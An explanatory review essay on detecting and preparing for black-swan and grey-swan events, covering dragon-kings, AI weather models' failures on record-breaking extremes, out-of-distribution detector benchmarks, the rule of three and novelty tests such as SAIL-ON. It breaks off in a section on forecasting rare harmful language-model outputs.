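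Even this may be impossible. Jin reviews proofs that no algorithm can achieve it when changes are unpredictable enough. Some of these proofs don't apply if the environment is assumed to change smoothly, but Jin warns that such assumptions may exclude black swans. Detectors have the same problem, since their guarantees also depend on assumptions about the unknown event.

*Position* focuses instead on whether average regret falls over time as developers discover failures and update their models. On this view, a claim that a system has passed a single, definitive robustness test is a warning sign. The paper recommends that developers repeat stress tests throughout a system's use, mostly in simulation or on a small scale, so that they can recover from the failures. This is sensible for risks whose small failures resemble the large ones, such as new ways of getting around a chatbot's safeguards,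 but less promising for a disaster that has no small version. It also takes computing power and specialist skills that many laboratories cannot afford.

### Black swans in a world that has not changed

Stress tests help only if the people who design them judge the dangers correctly. Lee and colleagues argue that misjudging those dangers can cause black swans even in an unchanging environment. They use Markov decision processes, which describe a situation by its possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state, and the reward for each action in each state.

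The argument compares three such processes. The ground process has the real probabilities and rewards. The human process is the same world as people perceive it, where a function *w* distorts the probabilities and a function *u* distorts the rewards. The human-estimation process is the one an agent estimates from data gathered through that perception.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short cut across a frozen lake. Each safe crossing earns 1, but one crossing in 1,000 takes it onto thin ice, which costs 2,000. The average crossing therefore loses about 1. The designers believe that thin ice is impossible, and would put the cost at only 100 if asked. Simplified slightly, a state and action form a black swan under the definition if

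- the real probability is above 0 but below a small number ε, while the perceived probability is 0; and
- *R* − *u*(*R*) < −*C*, where *R* is the real reward, *u*(*R*) the perceived one and *C* a large number.

Here *R* − *u*(*R*) = −2,000 − (−100) = −1,900, so driving onto thin ice qualifies if ε is 0.01 and *C* is 1,000.

Lee and colleagues proved that as the agent gains experience, its estimate of a plan's value converges to the value in the human process. In the example, that is a gain of 1 per crossing instead of a loss of 1. Under their assumptions, collecting more data never closes the gap between the human and ground processes. This could happen if engineers mistook the records of lost robots for sensor faults and deleted them.

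Collecting more data through the same mistaken perception therefore doesn't help designers. People have to correct their beliefs about how likely and how bad events are, more often when those beliefs are badly distorted or the neglected events are less rare. Lee and colleagues don't say how anyone would find the errors. Stream monitors would also have no shift to detect in the lake example, because the lake hasn't changed.

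The evidence that real black swans arise this way is thin. Lee and colleagues cite Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that went bankrupt in 2008. They say its capacity to absorb losses stayed the same over its last 72 hours and only investors' perception changed. But when lenders lose faith in a bank that depends on borrowing, the bank's situation changes too. They also cite people who pay a premium of 15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, when the average loss is 10. Those people give a rare loss too much weight, but a black swan requires them to ignore it.

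### Sornette's dragon-kings

Lee and colleagues write that Lehman failed without any precursor. In *Mastering Uncertainty*, however, the physicist Didier Sornette (2025) lists the wider 2008 crash among those with distinct warning patterns and calls the black swan view of finance a myth.

If all events in a system follow one power law, large events probably have the same causes as small ones. A great earthquake would then be a small one that kept growing, and nothing at its start would distinguish it from the others. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, argues that many of the largest events are too large to fit the power law. He calls them dragon-kings and attributes them to separate mechanisms, usually self-amplifying feedback.

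His financial evidence concerns runs of losses. The Nasdaq share index falls by 10% in a day about once in four years, or one trading day in 1,000. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 4 million years, but markets have had many crashes of that size in recent decades. A single distribution fits about 99% of the index's runs of losses, but not the few largest. Across several markets, two thirds of such outliers were crashes that followed bubbles.

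Feedback can give a warning because it makes a signal accelerate towards the moment of failure, *t*_c:

signal ∝ 1 / (*t*_c − *t*)^*p*

If *p* is 1, a signal that measures 1 with eight hours left measures 2 with four hours left and 4 with two. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so engineers can extrapolate to the end. They use a similar method on the carbon-composite pressure tanks in rockets, recording the sounds of tiny cracks as the load rises. In 2009 Sornette reported that the European aerospace industry used this method routinely.

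Landslides are less regular. *Endo-exo framework for a unifying classification of episodic landslide movements* (Lei and Sornette, 2024) needed two values of *p* to describe one slope's movement before it collapsed, about 1.88 at first and 0.49 in the final stage. Extrapolating from the early stage would have given the wrong curve. Financial warnings are even harder to assess. Sornette says his group warned of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of large falls in Chinese shares, but these successes are weak evidence without a count of the false alarms.

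The theory predicts dragon-kings, and therefore precursors, only where a system's parts are strongly coupled and similar to one another. Elsewhere, it predicts ordinary extremes that can't be forecast. Sornette describes an experiment on rats given a drug that causes seizures. In nine rats given a lower dose, the seizures' energies followed a power law. In 19 rats given the highest tolerable dose, which couples brain cells more strongly, there was an additional group of large seizures. This supports the proposed mechanism, though it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted a particular seizure.

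A detector built on this theory would look for acceleration instead of unfamiliarity, much as the wastewater programs look for exponential growth. It could detect an event unlike any in the record, but only if someone had chosen the right quantity to measure.

Sornette compares passive protection to a motorcyclist's helmet and says that a rider who has to rely on it has already failed. The comparison supports trying to detect danger early, but it is a poor argument against having passive protection as well.

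### Safeguards that need a trigger

A spending limit or a spare generator's capacity is in place before a shock arrives, but a fallback is useful only if something triggers it at the right time. Researchers who favour detection, such as Hendrycks and colleagues, give this as their main reply, and even *Position* includes anomaly detection and fallback modes in its checklist.

Their other reply is that permanent protection limits what a system can do. Lee and colleagues point out that methods which prepare for the worst case become overly conservative once that case includes black swans, and may avoid every risky activity.

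Suppose a dangerous shock comes once in ten years on average, and a cautious mode prevents all the harm but costs 20 a year if it is always on. A detector catches half the shocks in time, and its alarms cost 0.5 a year. The average yearly costs are then:

| Policy | If a shock costs 100 | If a shock costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10 | 100 |
| Cautious mode only after an alarm | 5.5 | 50.5 |
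| Cautious mode always on | 20 | 20 |

The detector is the best choice for the smaller loss, and permanent caution is best for the larger one. But the calculation assumes that shocks come once in ten years, and Taleb denies that anyone can know how often a black swan will occur. He would pay for protection anyway where the loss would be ruinous, just as people don't need evidence that a gun is loaded to refuse Russian roulette. However, no one can afford permanent protection against every conceivable shock, so someone still has to decide which losses count as ruinous.

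## Whether models cope with events beyond their record

If a learned model performs well in situations unlike its training data, a separate detector adds little. Weather forecasting offers the cleanest tests of whether models can do this, because the record is long and researchers can remove chosen events before training.

A physics-based forecast starts from the current state of the atmosphere and solves equations to predict what comes next. The same equations apply when a temperature passes the local record. AI weather models instead learn from past weather how one state leads to the next, mostly using ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere. They now match or beat physics-based models on most overall scores.

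### Removing the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial grey swans by leaving real storms out of the training data for the AI model FourCastNet. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so they removed every moment between 1979 and 2015 when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly the threshold for Category 3. They then tested the model on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

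Removing the strong cyclones took out a quarter of the training data, so the researchers also trained a version with a random quarter removed instead, drawn only from data without strong cyclones. Two further versions each lacked the strong cyclones from just one ocean basin. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, which made 25 models.

| Missing from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
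|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, with all strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| Strong cyclones everywhere in the tropics | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific | Pacific storms intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Atlantic storms intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

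In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a day. Sun and colleagues made 255 forecasts of it with models trained on the full data and another 255 with models trained without strong cyclones, in each case running five trained models from 51 slightly different starting states. Almost all the forecasts from the full-data models reached Category 5, about a day late. All 255 from the other models had Lee weakening at first, and its central pressure stayed above 980 hPa throughout the five-day forecasts. If a forecast began when a storm was already stronger than any in the training data, the model tended to weaken it towards intensities found in that data.

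The usual checks would not have exposed the problem, because the version trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms.

The model's training data included many pressures below 988 hPa from storms outside the tropics. These did not help, probably because those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones are driven by heat released as water vapour condenses.

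### Borrowing from other regions

The versions that lacked one basin did much better, which suggests the model can apply what it learned in one ocean to another. This surprised Sun and colleagues because the inputs implicitly reveal the location. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version without strong Pacific cyclones did about as well as the full version.

The Atlantic result is weaker evidence of learning from few examples than the Pacific one. Only about 9% of the cyclones removed in the global version came from the North Atlantic, compared with about 51% from the Western Pacific, so the model without the North Atlantic cyclones still trained on most of the world's strong cyclones.

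A follow-up by members of the same team examined the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024. According to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), the rainfall was about twice the region's highest value in the training data, yet the AI models GraphCast and AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead. The follow-up attributes this to similar events in other regions in the training data, an effect it calls "translocation".

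Dubai's rain was therefore a grey swan for the city but perhaps not for the models. A global model has an advantage over any local record because an event that has never happened in one place has often happened elsewhere. It loses this advantage when its training data contains no such event from anywhere, as with the version trained without any strong cyclones.

### Records for heat, cold and wind

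Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested many more events without removing any. For each land location and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, then looked for later values beyond them. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. These records are not independent, since one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring locations.

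One study compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all weather in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and the gap was largest in forecasts for the next few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

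The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, while the error of HRES on cold records stayed nearly constant. Zhang and colleagues write that the AI models behave as if they had an "implicit (soft) cap" near the most extreme value in each location's training data.

Any such ceiling would have to be specific to a place and time of year, because the training data often included higher temperatures than the ones the models failed to predict. A record for January in one place may be an ordinary temperature there in April, or in January somewhere warmer. In the cyclone experiment, by contrast, the training data contained no tropical storms of the required strength.

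### How much of the ceiling comes from the scoring

All three AI models are deterministic, meaning they give one forecast instead of a range. Training rewards them for predicting the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme.

Suppose that on a certain kind of day the temperature averages 38 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, nobody can predict it more closely, and the local record is 40 °C. A perfect forecast of the average is always 38 °C, which is 3 degrees too low on a day that reaches 41 °C and 5 degrees too low on a day that reaches 43 °C. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though the forecast cannot be improved. A warning service needs the probability that the record will be broken, which a perfect probabilistic forecast would put at 16%.

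*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and concludes that growing errors alone do not prove a ceiling. The argument does not account for all the evidence, because Zhang and colleagues also compared the models using a method that counts false alarms, and HRES still did better.

The results also depend on the reference used for scoring. Zhang and colleagues mostly scored the AI models against ERA5, and HRES against the European Centre's own analysis of the weather. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored all the models against ERA5, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records, but HRES had the smallest errors when all were scored against the European Centre's analysis. HRES had smaller errors on wind records with either reference, so the finding for wind is more secure than the finding for temperature.

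Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble because they learn from the same history. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, tested two of them on heat over land in 2022 and found the opposite. They compared the models with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, before and after a standard statistical correction to that ensemble.

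| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed for each one predicted |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 0.97 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| Physics-based, raw | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |

The ideal value in the last column is 1. The correction made the physics-based ensemble miss far fewer records, but it then predicted too many. All the models did worse when checked against measurements from weather stations. About half of the station records were hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for the raw physics-based ensemble. Even the AI models' miss rate is high for a warning system.

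Much of the lead also comes from days when no record was broken. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2's two-day forecasts beat the physics-based ensemble by 21% on a score that covers only the part of the forecast beyond the heat record. About 99% of this gain came from cases in which the record was not broken. When they scored the whole forecast only on cases in which it was broken, WeatherNext 2 was 3% worse. For wind, two of the four AI ensembles they tested lost their advantage for the most extreme records at longer lead times, and another was worse throughout.

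These results make a general ceiling on temperature unlikely in current models, but they provide much less evidence about storms. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and still conclude that physics-based models generally do better on records. However, only a handful of those studies address records, and nearly all the tests used deterministic models.

### Where a cyclone goes and how strong it gets

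Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones of at least hurricane strength, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. They turned the positions in each ensemble into a probability map and checked the probability density at the storm's actual position.

FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, did better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored. It typically assigned about two and a half times as much probability density to the storm's true position as the ensemble did, based on the difference in average score. GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, did better than the ensemble for 78% of the storms. In the earlier years, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 did better for 68%.

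The comparison excludes the other 12 storms of 2025 because at least one of the three ensembles had too few forecasts with an identifiable track. It therefore leaves out some of the storms that were hardest to anticipate. Excluding them probably did not favour FGN over the physics-based ensemble, since 79% of FGN's forecasts contained the right storm, compared with 66% of the physics-based ensemble's.

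FGN and GenCast did less well at predicting strength. They made the peak winds too weak at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The AI models' winds resembled those in ERA5, which understates cyclone winds, even though both models had further training on the European Centre's more detailed analyses. Some of the weakness may therefore come from the data rather than from an inability to extrapolate.

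These findings are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and those winds are usually ordinary even when the storm is exceptional, so the version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones could still predict where Category 5 storms would go. Most of the 178 storms were also within the record, because the sample starts at Category 1 and the models had trained on decades of strong cyclones. Accurate forecasts of their tracks are therefore evidence of skill with rare events, but not with unprecedented ones.

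A storm's location can also be hard to predict. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall from 2020 to 2024, but worse when the track had a rare sudden turn, as Typhoon Khanun's did in 2023. This suggests that the models struggle with whichever quantity is unfamiliar, even if it is the path of an otherwise ordinary storm.

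### Adding storms that never happened

As one remedy, Sun and colleagues suggest using physics-based models to generate synthetic grey swans for the training data, since giving more weight to rare storms cannot help if the data contains none. An AI model that needs little compute could pick out which simulations are heading towards an extreme, and the physics-based model's computing time would then go to those.

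Hakim and Agrawal propose using their altered hurricanes for this purpose, among others. Their version of Fiona reached a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's, and they produced similar grey swans from four other Atlantic hurricanes. Such storms still need checking, because a model that generates them may have poorly learned the physics of strong storms.

Generative models may be able to produce events outside the range of their training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model trained without the 96 rain periods that had the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen generated 32 versions of each storm from its first rainfall, and many fell in the excluded range. This is a better result than FourCastNet's, but the task was easier because StormGen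 was instructed to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecaster has to work out whether a storm will become extreme.

Training a model on synthetic storms makes grey swans familiar to it, which reduces the need to detect them but not the need to detect black swans.

### Whether the models' uncertainty rose before they failed

A model that fails on new events is much less dangerous if its uncertainty rises first, because the rise can trigger an alarm. None of these studies measured whether this happens for events beyond the record, though several came close.

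For Hurricane Lee, 255 forecasts put the storm well short of Category 5, and all were wrong. Sun and colleagues write that the model gave "no signal that its forecast is inaccurate". They show how widely the forecasts varied, but do not test whether the spread was larger for storms the model got wrong. They call for research on early signs of failure. The three models in the main comparison by Zhang and colleagues each give a single forecast, so they have no spread to examine.

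The most encouraging evidence is for temperature. Wessel and colleagues found that the AI ensembles' errors grew with their spread by about the right amount, although WeatherGen's spread was slightly too small in the most uncertain cases. But this result covers all land temperatures in 2022, and only a small share of those were records, so the ensembles may still have been confident on the days when they missed records.

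The ensembles' spread was unreliable around cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues ranked the reference wind among the forecasts at each point and found that in 2025 it fell outside the AI ensembles' range too often, especially above the highest forecast. The AI ensembles were therefore overconfident, while the physics-based ensemble tended to spread too widely. An overconfident ensemble could still work as a detector if its spread rose before failures, since operators could lower the detection threshold, but whether it rose has not been measured.

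A detector could instead check the input. In the cyclone experiment, a check on tropical pressure would have caught the forecasts that began with a storm already below 988 hPa, because the model had never seen pressure that low in the tropics. A check on pressure worldwide would have missed them, because storms elsewhere often go that low. In the forecasts that began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the pressure was still within the range the model had seen, so even the tropical check would have raised no alarm until new observations arrived about a day later. Losing that much lead time is serious when a storm can strengthen as fast as Lee did.

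Checking whether a forecast obeys the laws of physics may not help either, because a forecast that badly underestimates a storm's strength can still describe a plausible, weaker storm. In a real cyclone, the wind and the pressure gradient are in a known balance. FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance near the storm's centre, but the version that failed was not noticeably worse in this respect than the version that worked. Chalumeau and colleagues also found that FGN and GenCast kept a realistic relationship between wind and pressure even while making storms too weak.

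Comparing an AI model with a physics-based one is more promising, because their errors have different causes. Other AI models would be a poorer check if they fail in the same cases. Zhang and colleagues found that the three AI models tended to predict records in the same cases. They infer that the models also make the same mistakes, but some of this overlap would appear if the models were simply right in the same cases. They recommend running AI and physics-based models in parallel. A large disagreement could then serve as an alarm, but none of these studies tested one, and forecasters would have to keep paying for the supercomputers that AI models might otherwise replace.

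## Whether a detector of unprecedented events can be tested

Researchers test detectors of unprecedented events on anomalies they choose as substitutes, because nobody can supply a real black swan for a test. A good score shows that a detector can distinguish those anomalies from familiar data. How much it shows about other events depends on how the researchers chose the anomalies and who knew about them beforehand.

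### Near and far anomalies

In a typical test, researchers train a classifier on one collection of pictures, then give the detector a mixture of new pictures from that collection and pictures from elsewhere. They compute AUROC and FPR@95 from the detector's novelty scores. The benchmark OpenOOD specifies which collections to use so that different teams' results are comparable. Its ImageNet version treats the thousand ImageNet categories as familiar and groups five other collections by how close they are in meaning to those categories. The near OOD sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

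Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, compared 13 detectors on this benchmark, using the same vision transformer for all of them. One was their own, which checks whether a picture's strongest features have the usual proportions for the class that the network chose. These are the results for four of the detectors:

| Detector | Near OOD: FPR@95 | Far OOD: FPR@95 | Near OOD: AUROC | Far OOD: AUROC |
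|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 82% | 52% | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbours | 70% | 32% | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 66% | 30% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The new method | 65% | 25% | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The new method classified about two thirds of the near-OOD pictures as familiar, compared with a quarter of the far-OOD ones. The near-OOD sets also differed from each other, with 82% of SSB-hard and 48% of NINCO classified as familiar.

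Its average over all five collections was 41%, the best of the 13. That average depends on the mix of collections in the benchmark, which has two near sets and three far ones. With three near sets and two far ones of the same difficulty, it would have been about 49%. Nobody knows which mix resembles the black swans of the next decade. Oh and colleagues also chose some of the method's settings by how well they worked across benchmarks, and no one can tune a detector that way for an event that hasn't happened.

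### The Invisible Gorilla study

The terms "near" and "far" rest on the assumption that an anomaly is easier to detect the less it resembles familiar data. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a systematic exception. They tested 40 detection methods in 3,795 settings on seven benchmarks, including skin photographs, chest X-rays, and pictures of pills and metal nuts from factory inspections. Most of the anomalies were marks absent from the training pictures, such as ink on the skin.

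A network that classifies skin lesions bases its decisions on the lesion, which is usually reddish. A detector using the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, although black ink looks less like a lesion. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which many people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later experiments found that people notice an unexpected object more often if it resembles what they are watching.

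The red and black marks might have differed in some way other than colour, so the researchers recoloured the colour charts that appear in some skin photographs. Most methods still did worse when the chart's colour was unlike the lesion's. For the chest X-rays, they trained one set of networks on normal images, in which the heart is bright, and another on images with the heart darkened. The first set detected bright squares better than dark ones, and the second set did the reverse. This is strong evidence that the features the networks learned caused the difference in detection.

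Performance fell most for methods that use the network's internal features. On the real skin photographs, their AUROC was on average 0.071 lower for marks unlike the lesion, compared with 0.015 lower for methods that rely mainly on the classifier's confidence. For ink on metal nuts, the AUROC of nearest-neighbour scoring fell from 0.71 to 0.37, which is worse than guessing, though that test had only 16 anomalous pictures. This is probably because colour already varies a lot among familiar pictures, so scores such as the Mahalanobis distance give little weight to an unusual colour.

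These misses matter because black ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by about nine percentage points and purple ink by about 20. A team that tested its detector only with red ink would have thought it much safer than it was. The published scores also overstate how well the methods would do in practice, because they show each method at its best setting, which a developer can identify only with examples of the anomalies.

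Anthony and colleagues reduced the gap by removing the directions in feature space that responded most to the colour of the marks. They found these directions with colour charts, and the correction carried over to ink, a different kind of mark. But both anomalies varied in colour, and the researchers already knew that colour was the problem.

### How a test anomaly becomes familiar

The study left out CLIP and other large pretrained models because their training data probably includes the public test pictures or similar ones. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 strange pictures as a test. Other people repost and describe them, and web crawlers collect the copies and descriptions for training data. The next general-purpose model then trains on the test, which will probably raise its score. A written description alone may be enough to make an anomaly familiar to a language model.

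Developers also adapt their detectors to a public test, even if their models never train on it. Suppose a team tries 100 equally good versions of a detector and keeps the one with the highest AUROC. If chance typically moves each measured score by 0.02, the winner will look about 0.05 better than it is. A secret test prevents this only while it stays secret and developers can't submit many versions to it.

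### Ten events in a million inputs

Benchmarks usually contain thousands of anomalies, whereas a deployed detector may receive very few. Suppose ten of a million inputs are true events, and a detector misses 60% of them and flags 5% of the ordinary inputs. The best near-OOD result in the table is slightly worse, with 65% missed at the same false-alarm rate.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| True events (10) | 4 | 6 |
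| Ordinary inputs (999,990) | about 50,000 | about 950,000 |

Only about one alarm in 12,500 is real. Catching all ten events would improve this to one in 5,000, which would still be almost useless to operators, so the false alarm rate matters far more. For half of the alarms to be real while the detector still catches four events, it could flag only four ordinary inputs in the million. FPR@95 describes the detector when it flags 50,000 ordinary inputs, so it is a poor guide to how many events the detector would catch if it could flag only four.

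### What a clean record proves

It takes a lot of data to show that a false alarm rate is as low as four in a million, even if the detector never makes a mistake during the test. If each ordinary input independently has a probability *p* of causing a false alarm, the chance of no false alarms in *n* inputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, a clean record rules out any *p* that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The limit is therefore the value at which

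(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* log(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent ordinary inputs, the rule of three puts its false alarm rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show a rate below four in a million, a team needs 750,000 ordinary inputs without a false alarm. ImageNet's standard validation set has 50,000 pictures, so a perfect result on it would only show that the rate is below 60 in a million.

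*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a lower rate, they would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show a lower injury rate. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, and its successor, Waymo, has since driven hundreds of millions.

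A single death during the test would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles if the true rate equalled that of human drivers.

The calculation assumes that the future resembles the test. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher quoted by Derek Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describes this assumption as "invariance in a system and the way it is used". If a software update or a new city changes the distribution, the miles driven before the change no longer support the same conclusion.

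It also assumes that miles are independent, which fails for an event that strikes every car at once. Kalra and Paddock mention crashes caused by cyberattacks as a possible new risk. If an attack could disable all 100 cars on the same day, the fleet's record counts as 12.5 years of observation, regardless of the 275 million miles driven. By the rule of three, the record shows only that such attacks happen less often than about once every four years. A clean record also gives no upper bound on the harm one attack would do.

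A detector's miss rate is harder to measure than its false alarm rate. A million inputs that contain no events can show that false alarms are rare, but not how many events the detector would miss. To show that it misses fewer than 5% of events, the detector must catch about 59 events in a row. Those events must also come from the same population as future ones, and nobody has such a population to sample for black swans.

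### Estimating the chance of a new type

The rule of three concerns one named kind of failure. Alan Turing found a way to estimate the chance of meeting a kind that has never occurred, while he was breaking German codes in the Second World War. His colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If *N* inputs include *N*₁ types that have occurred exactly once, then

P(next input is of a new type) ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

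Suppose a company sorts 10,000 requests to its chatbot into types, and 50 of the types have occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next request is of a new type is 50 / 10,000, or 0.5%. This is the chance that a request picked at random from the 10,000 is the only one of its type. If every request comes from the same distribution, the next request has about the same chance of being a type that none of the earlier ones was.

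The Good–Turing estimate comes close to measuring unknown unknowns because it doesn't require a list of the missing types. However, it depends on how people sort inputs into types. If every different wording counts as its own type, nearly every type occurs once and the estimate approaches 100%. It also gives harmless new types the same weight as dangerous ones.

The estimate fails when the distribution shifts. Suppose that 5% of requests suddenly switch to types that have never occurred. The chance of a new type jumps to about 5.5%, but the estimate stays at 0.5% because it uses only past requests. After 100 more requests, including five or six new types, it has risen only to about 0.55%. Using only the latest 100 requests does not solve the problem, because many old types would be missing from them and would look new when they recurred. Operators most need the estimate during events such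 as a pandemic or a war, but these can change what people ask within days and so make it least reliable.

### Novelties that developers have not seen

A fairer test needs someone other than the developers to devise the surprises. DARPA (2019), the US military's research agency, announced a programme, SAIL-ON, that required teams to build both software for generating novel situations and systems that could identify and respond to them. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, explain that the same people often design an AI system and its tests, so the novelties are not truly unanticipated. SAIL-ON, which ran until 2023, put a firewall between the ten teams that built AI agents and the six that evaluated them.

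One test used a Monopoly simulator, described in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025), that can change the rules, the board or the dice during play. Agents had to respond immediately, without stopping to retrain. For example, a player must normally own both blue properties, Boardwalk and Park Place, before building on either. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, its owner can build there at once, which is a big advantage. If both turn lime green, the change looks just as strange but does not affect strategy.

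In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report how their agent performed when independent evaluators tested it. Each trial had 100 games, and a hidden novelty appeared in one game and stayed for the rest. The agent won 76% of games before the novelty appeared. The ranges below cover three levels of difficulty.

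| What changed | Novelties detected by this agent | Novelties detected by the best rival | Games won by this agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values such as rents or mortgage rates | 75–90% | 20–90% | 62–94% |
| New classes of property or action | 40–48% | 20–24% | 29–71% |
| Layout of the board or colour groups | 32–52% | 3–20% | 75–82% |

The agent compared the game with a stored record of expected values, such as rents and the odds of each dice roll. This probably explains why it did best on changed values. Its developers had anticipated that values might change, though they did not know which one would.

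The agent often missed changes to the layout and still won about as many games as before. With the hardest new classes, it detected 48% of the novelties but won only 29% of its games. Holder, Langley and colleagues similarly concluded from the whole programme that an agent's performance after a novelty does not directly depend on detecting it accurately. This suggests that some systems can cope with surprises without detecting them, at least in games.

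In the detection figures, a trial counted as correct if the agent raised its first alarm after the novelty appeared, so an agent that always waited until the last game to raise an alarm would have been right every time. SAIL-ON therefore also measured the delay before detection.

The SAIL-ON programme found no clear way to tell in advance how difficult a novelty would be. One way to gauge difficulty is to test people on the same task. *NovPhy* (2023), a SAIL-ON test that changes the physics of a simulated world, tested both people and AI agents of the time, and found that people did better.

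Results like these can support the claim that a detector catches some changes its developers did not know about. A public benchmark cannot support a claim that strong, but keeping the novelties secret also makes the results harder for outside reviewers to check. The results cannot show what share of real black swans the detector would catch, because somebody thought of every novelty and the teams had agreed on broad categories beforehand. Holder, Langley and colleagues write that "true open-world tasks are those we have not yet considered". The Monopoly novelties also persisted, so an agent that missed one in the first game could still detect it in a later game, whereas there may be no later chance in a sudden disaster.

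### Simulated shocks

Simulation lets evaluators start a shock at a known moment and repeat it many times. *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* (Holder, Eaves and colleagues, 2025) did this with sensor data from four homes. A program had to identify what the resident was doing, such as cooking or sleeping. The shock began on a random day between the 30th and the 50th of a 200-day trial.

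The researchers created eight types of shock at three levels of severity and ran 90 trials of each type. In one type, every sensor in a room stopped working. In another, up to three visitors arrived. A third suddenly replaced a quarter, half or all of a healthy older adult's data with data from a cognitively impaired one whose home had the same floor plan. More severe shocks tended to be easier to detect but harder to adapt to.

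The OTACON system calculates how surprising each new reading is under a model of ordinary life in the home, then looks for a lasting change in that surprise. Its developers learned what the shocks were only after the evaluation. OTACON recognized activities better than a standard method after all eight types of shock. This is evidence that it adapted well, but it does not measure how reliably OTACON detected the shocks.

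The researchers did not introduce new activities into the test, because they had no real data on any. This was reasonable, but it left out the kind of novelty that most resembles an unprecedented event. Tests with simulated shocks can support a claim such as "this detector usually notices the loss of the bedroom sensors within a week" if the simulated ordinary days are as varied as real ones, but not a claim about a shock that nobody could simulate. Removing the strongest cyclones from a weather model's training data, as Sun and colleagues did, makes the test events more realistic, but researchers still have to decide which events to remove.

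### Extrapolating from near misses

The rule of three uses only whether a failure happened. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) also uses how close each test came to failure. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has some probability *p* of producing a particular bad behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A test with one answer per query may find no failures even though a few queries have a much higher *p* than the rest.

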